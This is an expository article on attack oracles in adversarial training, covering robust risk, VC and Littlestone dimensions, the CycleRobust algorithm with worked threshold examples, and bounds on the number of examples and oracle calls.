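# Attack Oracles in Adversarial Training: What a Perfect Oracle Assumes and Where Practical Attacks Fall Short

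## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and how learning is measured

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong answer. The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to give the right answer on the altered inputs. The result depends on how good the attacks are. Learning theorists often set this dependence aside by assuming an attack oracle, an idealized attacker that never misses an altered input on which the model is wrong, whereas practical attacks do miss some.

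The best-known adversarial example is a picture of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and his colleagues then raised or lowered each pixel value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, using the gradient of the network's loss to choose the direction. The picture looks unchanged to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

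Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples using a model that scores an input by a weighted sum of its $n$ numbers. If an attacker moves every number by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $\varepsilon$ times $n$ times the average size of a weight. For 150,000 numbers, a step of 0.007 and weights of size 0.01, the rise is 10.5. Random steps of the same size would mostly cancel and typically shift the score by about 0.03. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like weighted sums for one step along the gradient to work, and on several networks it did.

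Models remain vulnerable to adversarial examples after a decade of research. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) shows that long-established techniques can still mislead commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3. In most cases, the attacks changed each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255.

### Perturbation sets and robust risk

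To reason about attacks, one first has to say which alterations count. The perturbation set $U(x)$ contains every altered version of an input $x$ that the adversary may submit in its place. In the general theory $U(x)$ can be almost anything: Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, requires only that it not be empty. The standard choice for images is a ball of small pixel changes,

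$$U(x) = \{z : \|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\},$$

where $\|z-x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Every pixel may move by up to $\varepsilon$, independently of the others.

The ball approximates the set of images that a person would take for the same picture, which is harder to define. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees hardly alters what it shows but can change many pixel values by a lot, so the rotated copy usually lies outside a small ball. A ball that is too large contains images that don't deserve the same label as $x$, which violates the definition's assumption that everything in $U(x)$ does. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an adversary who may move pixel values by more than half of their range can turn any picture uniformly grey, so no classifier could be right.

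A predictor $h$ is a function from inputs to labels. A successful perturbation, or counterexample, is a member of $U(x)$ that $h$ labels wrongly. Robust risk is the probability that a fresh example has at least one:

$$R_U(h; D) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,\text{some } z \in U(x) \text{ has } h(z) \ne y\,\big].$$

Here $D$ is the unknown distribution of inputs $x$ and their correct labels $y$. If $U(x)$ contains only $x$, robust risk reduces to the ordinary error rate. Otherwise it can be much higher, because a single misclassified point in $U(x)$ makes the whole example count as an error.

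Threshold functions on a line give a simple example of the difference between ordinary and robust risk. The threshold $h_a$ labels every number at or above $a$ as 1 and every number below it as 0. Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the correct label switches at 0.5, and an adversary may move an input by up to 0.1. The threshold at 0.5 makes no mistakes on unperturbed inputs, but its robust risk is 0.2 because the adversary can push any input between 0.4 and 0.6 across the boundary.

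### The two jobs in adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a minimization with a maximization inside it. With $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $L$ for its loss, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{z \in U(x)} L(\theta, z, y)\Big].$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker holds the model fixed and looks for the altered input on which its loss is highest. The trainer then adjusts the parameters to reduce this worst loss, which is the outer minimization. In practice the two steps alternate. The training program takes a batch of examples, attacks the current model on each, replaces the originals with the perturbed versions and takes an ordinary training step. It then attacks again, because perturbations found for the old parameters may not work against the updated ones.

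An attacker cannot check every allowed perturbation. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, and if each may move by up to 8 steps in either direction, $U(x)$ holds up to $17^{3072}$ images, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Random perturbations are little help either, as Goodfellow and colleagues found on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their one-step gradient attack, which changed pixels by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, caused an ordinarily trained network to misclassify 89.4% of digits. Training on randomly perturbed digits left the error at 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Training on a mixture of clean and attacked digits reduced it to 17.9%. The 17.9% figure covers only the attack used in training, so it is only a lower limit on the robust risk.

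Robust risk counts wrong answers, but a count has no useful gradient, so the loss in the formula is a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. With two labels, the substitution doesn't hurt the attacker, because if any point in $U(x)$ is misclassified, the point with the highest cross-entropy is too. With more labels, the point with the highest cross-entropy can be classified correctly even though another point in $U(x)$ is misclassified. For example, a model might give the correct label a probability of 0.40 and two others 0.30 each at one point, and give the correct label 0.45 and a single rival 0.55 at another. The first point has the higher loss, but only the second is misclassified.

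In learning theory, robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) means choosing, from a fixed class, the predictor for which the fewest training examples have a successful perturbation. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, treat RERM as the formal version of adversarial training, which they describe as arguably the most successful defence in practice.

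Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, implies that if the loss is sufficiently smooth, the trainer needs only the worst perturbation from the attacker. The trainer can hold that perturbation fixed and compute the gradient as if the perturbed example were an ordinary training input, and a step against that gradient lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that the theorem does not strictly apply to their networks, because the loss has kinks and their attacks find only approximate maxima. In their experiments, the loss on perturbed examples still fell steadily.

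This is why it is natural to treat the attacker as a black box. The training step uses the perturbation regardless of how it was found, so one attack can replace another without any change to the trainer. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) gives a further reason. Most training methods are built for a particular $U$, which limits developers to sets with a simple formula, and nobody has a formula for "images that look the same to a person". If the learner only calls an attack procedure, developers can switch to a new kind of perturbation by supplying a new procedure, or cover several kinds at once by calling several procedures in turn. The ideal black box is the perfect attack oracle, which returns a successful perturbation whenever one exists and otherwise certifies that there is none.

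### Learning from random examples

Whether an attacker helps a learner depends on what counts as having learned. The usual standard is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner receives $m$ labelled examples drawn independently from $D$ and outputs a predictor. It may fail in two ways, and two numbers set the tolerance for them. The error $\varepsilon$ is the highest risk that the output may have. The failure probability $\delta$ allows for an unlucky sample: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw, the risk must stay within $\varepsilon$. The guarantee has to hold for every distribution $D$ that the setting permits, since the learner does not know which one it faces. In robust learning the risk in question is the robust risk. (Both literatures use the letter $\varepsilon$, for the radius of the ball in one and for the error in the other, and the two quantities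 have nothing to do with each other.)

Theorists compare the learner with a fixed class of predictors $H$, such as all thresholds or all neural networks of a given shape. In the realizable setting, some predictor in $H$ has zero robust risk, and the learner must achieve robust risk at most $\varepsilon$. The agnostic setting doesn't assume such a predictor exists, so the learner must instead get within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest robust risk in $H$.

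Realizability is a much stronger assumption in robust learning than in ordinary learning. In the threshold example above, ordinary learning is realizable because one threshold labels every unaltered input correctly. Robust learning is not realizable there, because moving the threshold to either side protects some inputs but exposes at least as many others, and no choice brings the robust risk below 0.2. If the data left a wide enough gap around 0.5, say with no inputs between 0.35 and 0.65, the threshold at 0.5 would have zero robust risk and the problem would be realizable. The realizable setting therefore assumes that inputs with different labels are far enough apart, given how far the adversary can move them, and that $H$ contains a predictor whose boundary runs between them.

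### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

The number of examples a learner needs depends on how rich the class $H$ is. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures richness by the labellings a class can produce rather than by its number of predictors, because a million nearly identical predictors may be no harder to learn than ten. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them, some predictor in the class gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

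A class of thresholds shatters any single point that has a threshold on each side of it. It cannot shatter two points, because no threshold labels the left point 1 and the right point 0. A class of ten thresholds and a class of a million therefore both have VC dimension 1.

In ordinary learning, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension $d$ is finite. Up to constant factors, the best learners need $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples in the realizable setting and $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ in the agnostic one. Cutting the error from 10% to 1% takes roughly ten times as many examples in the realizable setting and a hundred times as many in the agnostic one. For thresholds in the realizable setting, 369 random examples suffice for an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, however finely the thresholds divide the line.

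All of this assumes that the examples are random. Littlestone dimension covers the case where an adversary chooses them one at a time. In each round, the adversary presents a point, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary reveals the correct one. The adversary may decide the labels as it goes, provided that at least one predictor in $H$ agrees with all of them. The Littlestone dimension of $H$ is the smallest upper bound on mistakes that any learner can guarantee.

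An equivalent definition of the Littlestone dimension uses complete binary trees in which each branching is a point and the two branches below it are its possible labels. The dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree in which every path from top to bottom matches some predictor in $H$. At every level of this tree, the adversary can follow the branch that contradicts the learner's prediction, and some predictor in $H$ will still match all the labels on the path.

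A line of 1,048,575 points has $2^{20}$ distinct thresholds. The adversary first presents the middle point and declares the learner's prediction wrong, which leaves half of the thresholds possible. It then does the same with the middle of the remaining stretch, and can force 20 mistakes by repeating this. The learner can limit its mistakes to 20 by always predicting the label that most of the remaining thresholds give, so that each mistake eliminates at least half of them. The Littlestone dimension is therefore exactly 20. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, state the general rule that the dimension for $c$ thresholds is $\log_2 c$, rounded down. They also work out the exact value for intervals, where the label is 1 between two endpoints and 0 elsewhere, and their formula gives 38 on the same line.

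| Class of predictors | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on 1,048,575 points | 1 | 20 |
| Intervals on the same points | 2 | 38 |
| Predictors that give the label 1 to at most $k$ points of an infinite set | $k$ | $k$ |
| Thresholds at every real number from 0 to 1 | 1 | infinite |

The VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, but the gap between them can be infinite, as the last row shows. On a continuous line, the adversary can always choose another point between the two that bracket the threshold, so it can keep forcing the learner to make mistakes indefinitely. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) describes classes with finite Littlestone dimension as "somewhat contrived" for this reason.

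Finite precision weakens the objection but does not remove it. A number stored in 32 bits takes at most $2^{32}$ values, so thresholds on such numbers have a Littlestone dimension of at most 32. The same halving argument gives a bound for any finite class, but the bound is of little use for large models. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has a Littlestone dimension of at most 32 million, which guarantees only that the learner makes no more than 32 million mistakes.

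Lower bounds for thresholds can also apply to other classes, because every class of Littlestone dimension $D$ contains a copy of a threshold class with about $\log D$ members. *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (Dharangutte and Sanyal, 2026) describes how Alon and colleagues earlier used this fact to extend a lower bound from thresholds to every such class, for learners whose output must not reveal much about any single training example.

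Adversarial training mixes the two kinds of example. The original training data are drawn at random from $D$, the setting that VC dimension describes. A counterexample is also a labelled example, made up of the altered input $z$ and the correct label $y$, but the attacker picks it after seeing the current predictor and may pick the least informative one available. A learner that corrects itself on one counterexample after another is therefore playing Littlestone's game, and on the million thresholds it may have to lose 20 rounds that it would not have lost with random data.

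## The perfect attack oracle and the simplest algorithm that uses it

In their 2021 paper on unknown perturbation sets, Montasser and colleagues define a perfect attack oracle $O_U$ by its answers. It takes a predictor $f$ and a labelled example $(x,y)$ and returns

$$O_U(f,(x,y)) = \begin{cases} \text{“robust”} & \text{if } f(z)=y \text{ for every } z \in U(x),\\ \text{some } z \in U(x) \text{ with } f(z)\neq y & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

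The first answer is a certificate and the second is a counterexample. If several counterexamples exist, the oracle may return any of them, so a theorem about the oracle must hold even when it returns the least helpful one.

A learner in this model starts with $m$ random labelled examples and no description of $U$. It may send the oracle any predictor with any labelled example, including examples outside the training set. The same learner must meet the PAC standard for robust risk for every possible $U$. Its oracle complexity is the number of oracle calls it needs.

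### From equivalence queries to attack oracles

Learning from an oracle's counterexamples predates research on adversarial examples. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studied equivalence queries, in which the learner submits a complete rule and the oracle either confirms that it is correct everywhere or returns an input on which it is wrong. One of Angluin's examples is the rule for deciding whether the first of two poker hands beats the second. A learner might guess that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. A pair of twos against a pair of jacks is a counterexample, because the first hand contains a pair but loses.

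Angluin required learners to succeed whichever counterexamples they received. Majority vote meets this requirement. It is the same halving strategy that limits a learner to 20 mistakes on a line of a million points. The learner submits the rule that labels each input as most of the remaining rules do. If it starts with $N$ rules, it needs about $\log_2 N$ queries.

Angluin showed that in ordinary learning, the learner can replace an equivalence query by testing its rule on a batch of random examples and treating any error as the counterexample. A rule that passes is probably correct on nearly all inputs from the same distribution, which is all PAC learning requires. Testing random perturbations doesn't give a similar guarantee for robust risk, because a successful perturbation counts towards that risk however rare it is. If one member of $U(x)$ in a million is successful, a thousand random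 draws will miss it 99.9% of the time.

An attack oracle is an equivalence query confined to the neighbourhood of one example. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, introduced it as a "mistake oracle". They wanted to know whether developers could get robust predictors by calling a non-robust learning algorithm as a black box. Their first method assumed that the learner could list every member of $U(x)$ for each training example. The number of calls to the non-robust algorithm grew only with the square of $\log |U|$, where $|U|$ is the size of the largest perturbation set. But memory and running time grew in proportion to $|U|$, which can reach $17^{3072}$ for a small colour image. With a mistake oracle, the learner no longer needs the list. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro considered this more realistic, since adversarial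 training already relies on an attacker to find mistakes.

They also showed that the oracle can be of little help if the learner can only combine it with an algorithm for ordinary PAC learning. Their construction has two training examples with opposite labels and $2k$ further points, split randomly and equally between the two examples' perturbation sets. The training data don't show which points belong to which example. Each oracle call reveals the label of at most one point, and they chose an ordinary learning algorithm that reveals as little as possible. The learner therefore needs about $k$ calls, roughly one per member of a perturbation set. Using an online learner, which has a guaranteed limit on its mistakes even when an adversary chooses the examples, removes this dependence on the size of $U$.

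### Which label is correct inside the perturbation set

The oracle compares $f(z)$ with $y$, the label of the original input, and so treats $y$ as the correct answer throughout $U(x)$. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, call this constant-in-the-ball robustness. The alternative, exact-in-the-ball robustness, compares $f(z)$ with the true label of $z$ itself. If $c(z)$ denotes the true label of an input $z$, the two versions of robust risk are

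$$R_{\text{const}}(h) = \Pr_{x}\big[\text{some } z \in U(x) \text{ has } h(z)\neq c(x)\big],$$

$$R_{\text{exact}}(h) = \Pr_{x}\big[\text{some } z \in U(x) \text{ has } h(z)\neq c(z)\big].$$

The two risks are equal if the true label never changes within a perturbation set, but otherwise they can differ widely. In the earlier example, where inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the adversary can move them by up to 0.1, the threshold at 0.5 had a robust risk of 0.2, which is its constant-in-the-ball risk. Its exact-in-the-ball risk is zero because it gives every input its true label. For the input 0.45, whose true label is 0, a perfect attack oracle may return 0.52 as a counterexample, even though the true label of 0.52 is 1. A learner that trains on this counterexample learns the wrong label for 0.52. Gourdeau and colleagues warn that such counterexamples can reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs.

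They suggest the constant version when a wide margin separates the classes, and the exact version when many inputs lie near the boundary. Under the constant version, the oracle needs only the label of $x$, because anyone can run the predictor on $z$ and compare its output with that label. Under the exact version, it needs the true label of every perturbed input. For this case, Gourdeau and colleagues define the local equivalence query, an oracle that checks whether the predictor agrees with the true labels everywhere within a given radius of a training input and returns a point of disagreement if there is one.

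### What else the definition assumes

By definition, the oracle never issues a false certificate, and it returns only points in $U(x)$ that $f$ labels incorrectly.

The oracle's $U$ must also match what the adversary can do once the predictor is in use. Gourdeau and colleagues proved, for exact-in-the-ball robustness, that even a slight mismatch can make learning impossible. Their proof uses bit strings as inputs. Suppose the adversary may flip up to three bits but the oracle searches only up to two flips. Under one candidate for the true rule, the label is 1 only when the first three bits are all 1. Under the other, it is 1 only when the first four are. Every training example is the all-zero string. Both candidates label every string within two flips of it 0, so the learner cannot distinguish them by querying the oracle. With three flips, the adversary can reach a string that starts 1110,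 on which the candidates disagree. If a coin toss decides which candidate is true, the learner's expected robust risk is at least one half, however many examples and queries it uses.

The oracle must accept any predictor, so a learner can, for example, use it to list a finite $U(x)$. The learner first submits a predictor that labels every input wrongly, which forces the oracle to return some member of $U(x)$. It then corrects the label of that point and queries the oracle again, until the oracle issues a certificate. Montasser and colleagues use a refined form of this method in an algorithm that needs fewer training examples. An attack program written only for neural networks could not process such artificial predictors.

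CycleRobust, the simplest algorithm in the same paper, requires less of the oracle. Montasser and colleagues note that the oracle only has to accept predictors from the class $H$. This is true if the online learner inside CycleRobust always proposes members of $H$, but that restriction can increase the number of queries the learner needs. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a class in which each predictor labels exactly one of $n$ points +1 and the rest −1. A learner that can propose only members of this class can need $n-1$ equivalence queries, because each counterexample may rule out only one point.

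The same thing can happen with an attack oracle. Suppose a training example has the label −1 and its perturbation set contains every point except one. Each non-robust predictor in the class has exactly one successful perturbation, the point it labels +1. A learner confined to the class may have to try $n-1$ of these predictors, although the Littlestone dimension of the class is only 1. The oracle would certify the predictor that labels everything −1 on the first call, but that predictor is not in the class. Braverman and colleagues prove that for finite classes, less adversarial counterexamples, such as random ones, reduce the number of equivalence queries to the order of the Littlestone dimension, even for learners confined to the class. Such counterexamples would not help here, because the oracle has only one to choose from for each non-robust predictor.

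Montasser and colleagues also assume that the oracle always gives the same answer for the same predictor and example, regardless of earlier queries. This assumption matters for the proof that CycleRobust generalizes. Oracle complexity counts calls, but not how long each one takes. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect oracle is generally intractable even for simple perturbation sets, so an algorithm that makes few calls may still be impossible to run.

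### How CycleRobust works

CycleRobust combines the oracle with an online learner, an algorithm that receives labelled points one at a time and updates its predictor as it goes. The procedure has five steps:

1. Start with an empty list $Z$ of counterexamples and the online learner's initial predictor $h$.
2. Take the next training example $(x_i, y_i)$ and send it to the oracle together with $h$.
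3. If the oracle issues a certificate, keep $h$ and go on to the next example.
4. If the oracle returns a point $z$, add $(z, y_i)$ to $Z$ and pass it to the online learner. Replace $h$ with the learner's new predictor and go on to the next example.
5. After the last example, output $h$ if this pass produced no counterexamples. Otherwise, start another pass from the first example.

The extra passes are necessary because a certificate applies only to the predictor that was tested. After an update, the new predictor may fail on an example that the old one passed. It may also still fail on the example that caused the update, because correcting the prediction for one perturbation may not correct it for the others. CycleRobust therefore stops only once the same predictor has passed every example.

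The online learner's limit on mistakes guarantees that this happens. Each counterexample is a mistake by the online learner, since its current predictor gave $z$ the wrong label. In the realizable setting, some predictor in $H$ is correct on every perturbation of every training example, so it agrees with everything in $Z$. This is Littlestone's game, with the oracle as the adversary. The best online learner for this game is the Standard Optimal Algorithm. For each input, it divides the remaining predictors according to the label they give, and chooses the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. Every mistake lowers the dimension of the remaining predictors by at least one, so the algorithm makes at most $\ell$ mistakes, where $\ell$ is the Littlestone dimension of $H$.

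The oracle can therefore return at most $\ell$ counterexamples. Every pass except the last produces at least one, so there are at most $\ell + 1$ passes and $m(\ell+1)$ calls. (The theorem in the paper states $m\ell$, which leaves out the final pass.)

Ordinary adversarial training also alternates between attack and correction, but it has no such limit. A gradient step may leave the counterexample misclassified or undo an earlier correction. In 2021, Montasser and colleagues knew of no formal guarantee that adversarial training yields predictors that withstand future attacks, even of the kind used in training.

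### A run with eight thresholds

In this small example, the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 7. For each $i$ from 0 to 7, the threshold $h_i$ labels $x$ as +1 if $x \le i$ and as −1 otherwise. The two training examples are the input 3, with label +1 and perturbation set {2, 3, 4, 5}, and the input 7, with label −1 and perturbation set {6, 7}. Only $h_5$ is robust on both.

The online learner uses majority vote and breaks ties in favour of +1. At the start, four of the eight thresholds label the input 4 as +1, which is a tie, and only three label 5 as +1, so the majority vote is the same as $h_4$.

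| Call | Predictor | Example | Oracle's answer | Thresholds that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $h_4$ | (3, +1) | Counterexample 5 | $h_5, h_6, h_7$ |
| 2 | $h_6$ | (7, −1) | Counterexample 6 | $h_5$ |
| 3 | $h_5$ | (3, +1) | Certificate | $h_5$ |
| 4 | $h_5$ | (7, −1) | Certificate | $h_5$ |

The first counterexample shows that 5 must be labeled +1, which eliminates $h_0$ to $h_4$. Of the three thresholds left, two label 6 as +1 but only one labels 7 as +1, so the vote now matches $h_6$. The second counterexample eliminates $h_6$ and $h_7$, which leaves only $h_5$. The second pass confirms that $h_5$ is robust on both examples. The Littlestone dimension of eight thresholds is 3, so the bound allows three counterexamples, and the oracle returned two.

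With the training examples in the opposite order, the run takes six calls. The first call certifies $h_4$ on (7, −1), but the second produces the counterexample 5, and the learner switches to $h_6$, which is not robust on (7, −1). The first certificate doesn't apply to $h_6$, so CycleRobust has to check (7, −1) again.

The bound on calls multiplies the number of examples by the number of possible mistakes because certificates can be lost in this way. Gourdeau and colleagues found that some classes avoid the multiplication. One is the class of conjunctions, which give the label 1 when certain bits of the input have required values. Their algorithm starts with a conjunction that is too strict and removes requirements one by one, and they show that no removal invalidates an earlier certificate. The algorithm needs at most $m + 2n$ calls for inputs of $n$ bits under exact-in-the-ball robustness.

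### Why the output is robust on new examples

CycleRobust outputs a predictor that has no successful perturbations on the training set, but this alone does not guarantee low robust risk. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, notes that adversarial training often produces models with low robust error on the training data but high robust error on new data. Some classes of VC dimension 1 cannot be robustly learned by any learner that, like RERM, must output a member of the class. CycleRobust's guarantee must therefore come from how it finds its predictor.

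At most $\ell$ of the $m$ training examples ever produce a counterexample. The oracle only certifies the others, which leaves the predictor unchanged. If we deleted any or all of these other examples and ran CycleRobust again, the online learner would receive the same counterexamples in the same order and end with the same predictor. Learning theorists call this a stable sample compression scheme, in which a few examples determine the output and removing any of the rest has no effect.

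The argument fails if the oracle's answers depend on earlier queries or on fresh random choices. Deleting an idle example could then change a later counterexample and therefore the final predictor.

Stability leads to a bound on the robust risk in a few steps. Let $k=\ell$ be the largest number of examples that can affect the output, and divide the training set into $2k$ blocks of equal size. The examples that matter lie in at most $k$ of the blocks, so CycleRobust would produce the same predictor from those $k$ blocks alone. That predictor has no successful perturbations on the $m/2$ examples in the other blocks, which played no part in choosing it. For any fixed choice of $k$ blocks, a predictor with robust risk above $\varepsilon$ would pass all $m/2$ of these independent tests with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{m/2}$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m/2}$. There are at most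 $4^k$ ways to choose $k$ blocks out of $2k$, so the total probability of a bad output is at most $4^k e^{-\varepsilon m/2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$, with a small correction for blocks of unequal size, gives

$$R_U(h; D) \le \frac{2}{m-2k}\Big(k \ln 4 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Theorem 1 of Montasser and colleagues puts the two results together. Up to a constant factor, CycleRobust needs

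$$m = \frac{\ell + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon} \text{ examples} \qquad\text{and}\qquad T = m\,\ell \text{ oracle calls.}$$

For thresholds on a line of 1,048,575 points, $\ell$ is 20. With 6,185 examples, the bound guarantees a robust risk of at most 1% with 95% confidence. That is about 17 times the 369 examples that suffice for ordinary learning. CycleRobust makes at most 21 passes over the 6,185 examples, or about 130,000 oracle calls.

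The 2020 paper contains an earlier algorithm that needs more examples but fewer oracle calls. It takes fresh examples one at a time, passes any counterexample to the online learner, and stops when the oracle has certified the same predictor on $(1/\varepsilon)\ln(\ell/\delta)$ examples in a row. A predictor with robust risk above $\varepsilon$ is unlikely to be certified that many times in a row. Montasser and colleagues bound both the number of examples and the number of calls by $2(\ell/\varepsilon)\ln(\ell/\delta)$, or about 24,000 of each in the threshold case. This algorithm also works if the oracle's choice of counterexample depends on earlier queries, because it tests each predictor only on examples that had no influence on it.

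Thresholds on a continuous line have infinite Littlestone dimension, so both bounds are infinite for them. More elaborate algorithms replace the Littlestone dimension with the VC dimension in the bound on the number of examples, but not in the bound on the number of oracle calls.

### New and combined perturbation sets

CycleRobust does not refer to $U$ and gets information about it only from the points that the oracle returns. The proof requires only that the oracle be perfect for $U$ and that some predictor in $H$ be robust to $U$, so the same bounds hold for any other perturbation set that meets these two conditions. Developers still have to specify the perturbation set, but only in the oracle.

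In an intermediate case, the learner doesn't know $U$ but has a finite list of candidates for it. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) handles this by running a separate online algorithm for each candidate, treating that candidate as the true set, and predicting by majority vote. CycleRobust needs no list because it gets all its information about $U$ from the oracle's counterexamples.

Montasser and colleagues suggest calling several oracles in turn, which gives a perfect oracle for the union of the oracles' perturbation sets. This combined oracle returns the first counterexample that any of them finds, and issues a certificate only if they all do.

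The union may not include combinations of perturbations. An image that an adversary has both rotated and altered pixel by pixel may belong to neither of the original sets, so protecting against the combination requires a separate oracle. A larger union also makes the realizable setting harder to satisfy, since a single predictor in $H$ must be robust to every set at once. In the threshold example, suppose we added a second oracle for an adversary that can change the input 7 to 5. The input 5 would then need the label +1 as a perturbation of 3 and −1 as a perturbation of 7. No threshold would be robust on both examples, so CycleRobust would find a counterexample on every pass.

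### An oracle that misses one point

Suppose the oracle in the threshold example always misses the input 6. The first call still returns the counterexample 5, and the learner moves to $h_6$ as before. On the second call, the oracle checks $h_6$ on (7, −1) and falsely certifies it, because $h_6$ labels 7 correctly and the oracle misses the error at 6. The second pass certifies $h_6$ on both examples, correctly for (3, +1) and falsely for (7, −1), so the loop stops.

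CycleRobust now outputs $h_6$ and wrongly reports it as robust on the whole training set, although an adversary can make it misclassify one of the two examples by changing 7 to 6. If the two examples are equally common in use, $h_6$ has a robust risk of 0.5, while $h_5$ has a robust risk of zero. Both runs take four calls and end with a pass that finds no counterexamples, so the developer has no sign that anything went wrong. More training data would not help, because the oracle would miss the same point each time.

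This faulty oracle is a perfect oracle for a smaller perturbation set in which 7 cannot become 6. Theorem 1 still holds for that smaller set, but the adversary can also use perturbations outside it. If an attack misses different points for different predictors, there may be no fixed set for which the attack is perfect, and the theorem may not apply.

An oracle can also err by returning a point outside $U(x)$. If it returned 6 as a perturbation of 3, the online learner would take +1 as the correct label for 6 and eliminate $h_5$, the only robust threshold. When $U$ has a simple formula, developers can guard against this by checking that each returned point lies in $U(x)$ and that the predictor mislabels it. A certificate is much harder to check because it covers every member of $U(x)$, so confirming it means repeating the whole search.

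## How many examples and oracle calls robust learning needs

Part of CycleRobust's dependence on the Littlestone dimension $\ell$ is avoidable, and the rest comes from learning about $U$ only through an oracle. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proved that a learner with a full description of $U$ can robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension $d$. With only the oracle, a learner can succeed for every possible $U$ exactly when $\ell$ is finite. CycleRobust shows that finite $\ell$ is enough, and a lower bound on oracle calls shows that it is necessary.

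### Searching for a hidden perturbation set

Montasser and colleagues prove the lower bound in their 2021 paper with a line of points and two labelled examples, the leftmost point (+1) and the rightmost (−1), each drawn half the time. An adversary secretly cuts the line somewhere between them. Every point to the left of the cut belongs to the leftmost point's perturbation set, and the rest belong to the rightmost point's. The threshold at the cut is robust on both examples. A predictor that mislabels even one point on the line fails on at least one example, so the learner has to find the cut to get a robust risk below 0.5.

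The training data are the same two examples wherever the cut lies, so they contain no information about it. The lower bound therefore holds even for a learner that knows the distribution $D$ completely, and more data cannot replace the oracle calls.

The oracle in this proof is perfect but unhelpful, because when there are several counterexamples, it returns the one nearest to the training example. Suppose the learner submits a threshold together with the leftmost example. The nearest point that the threshold labels −1 is the one just beyond the threshold. If that point lies to the left of the cut, the oracle returns it, and otherwise it issues a certificate. Either way, the learner finds out only which side of that point the cut is on.

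Other predictors reveal no more than this, so $T$ calls can distinguish at most $2^T$ cuts. A line of 1,048,575 points has 1,048,574 possible cuts, so the learner needs 20 calls. The paper's theorem gives a lower bound half as large, about 10. On a continuous line, the adversary can choose among any number of cuts, so no fixed number of calls is enough. A learner that knew $U$ could find the cut without calling the oracle.

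The proof extends to other classes because each contains about $\log_2 \ell$ thresholds. This rules out learning when $\ell$ is infinite but gives only a weak bound when $\ell$ is finite. For example, a class with $\ell = 2^{20}$ is guaranteed to contain only 20 thresholds, which gives a lower bound of three oracle calls, whereas CycleRobust may need over a million counterexamples. Montasser and colleagues left open whether every class requires a number of calls proportional to $\ell$, as thresholds do.

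### Why a robust learner may have to leave the class

In ordinary learning, choosing the member of $H$ with the fewest training errors always works if $d$ is finite and there are enough examples. RERM, its robust counterpart, can fail even when $d=1$ and the learner knows $U$. The 2019 paper shows that every proper learner, which must output a member of $H$, can fail in the same way.

A small version of the construction has 30 inputs, all labeled +1, whose perturbation sets don't overlap. The class contains one predictor for each choice of ten inputs. Each predictor labels all 30 inputs correctly but mislabels one perturbation of each of its ten inputs as −1. Every other predictor labels those ten perturbations +1.

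The VC dimension of this class is 1. Shattering two points requires a predictor that labels both −1, so both would have to be private points of the same predictor. But then no predictor labels just one of them −1.

Suppose that $D$ is uniform over 20 of the 30 inputs. The predictor that fails only on the other ten has zero robust risk, so the problem is realizable. A learner with ten training examples has seen at most ten inputs. If it must output a member of the class, it has to choose ten inputs to fail on. It can avoid the ones it has seen, but it must guess among the rest, and on average at least five of its ten guesses will be inputs that occur in $D$. Its expected robust risk is therefore at least 5/20, or 25%, even though its robust training error is zero.

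More data would solve this small problem, but the construction works with $3m$ inputs for any sample size $m$. Montasser and colleagues combine the constructions for all $m$ into one class, still of VC dimension 1, that no proper learner can robustly learn. A perfect attack oracle doesn't help, because the learner already knows $U$ but doesn't know which inputs occur in $D$.

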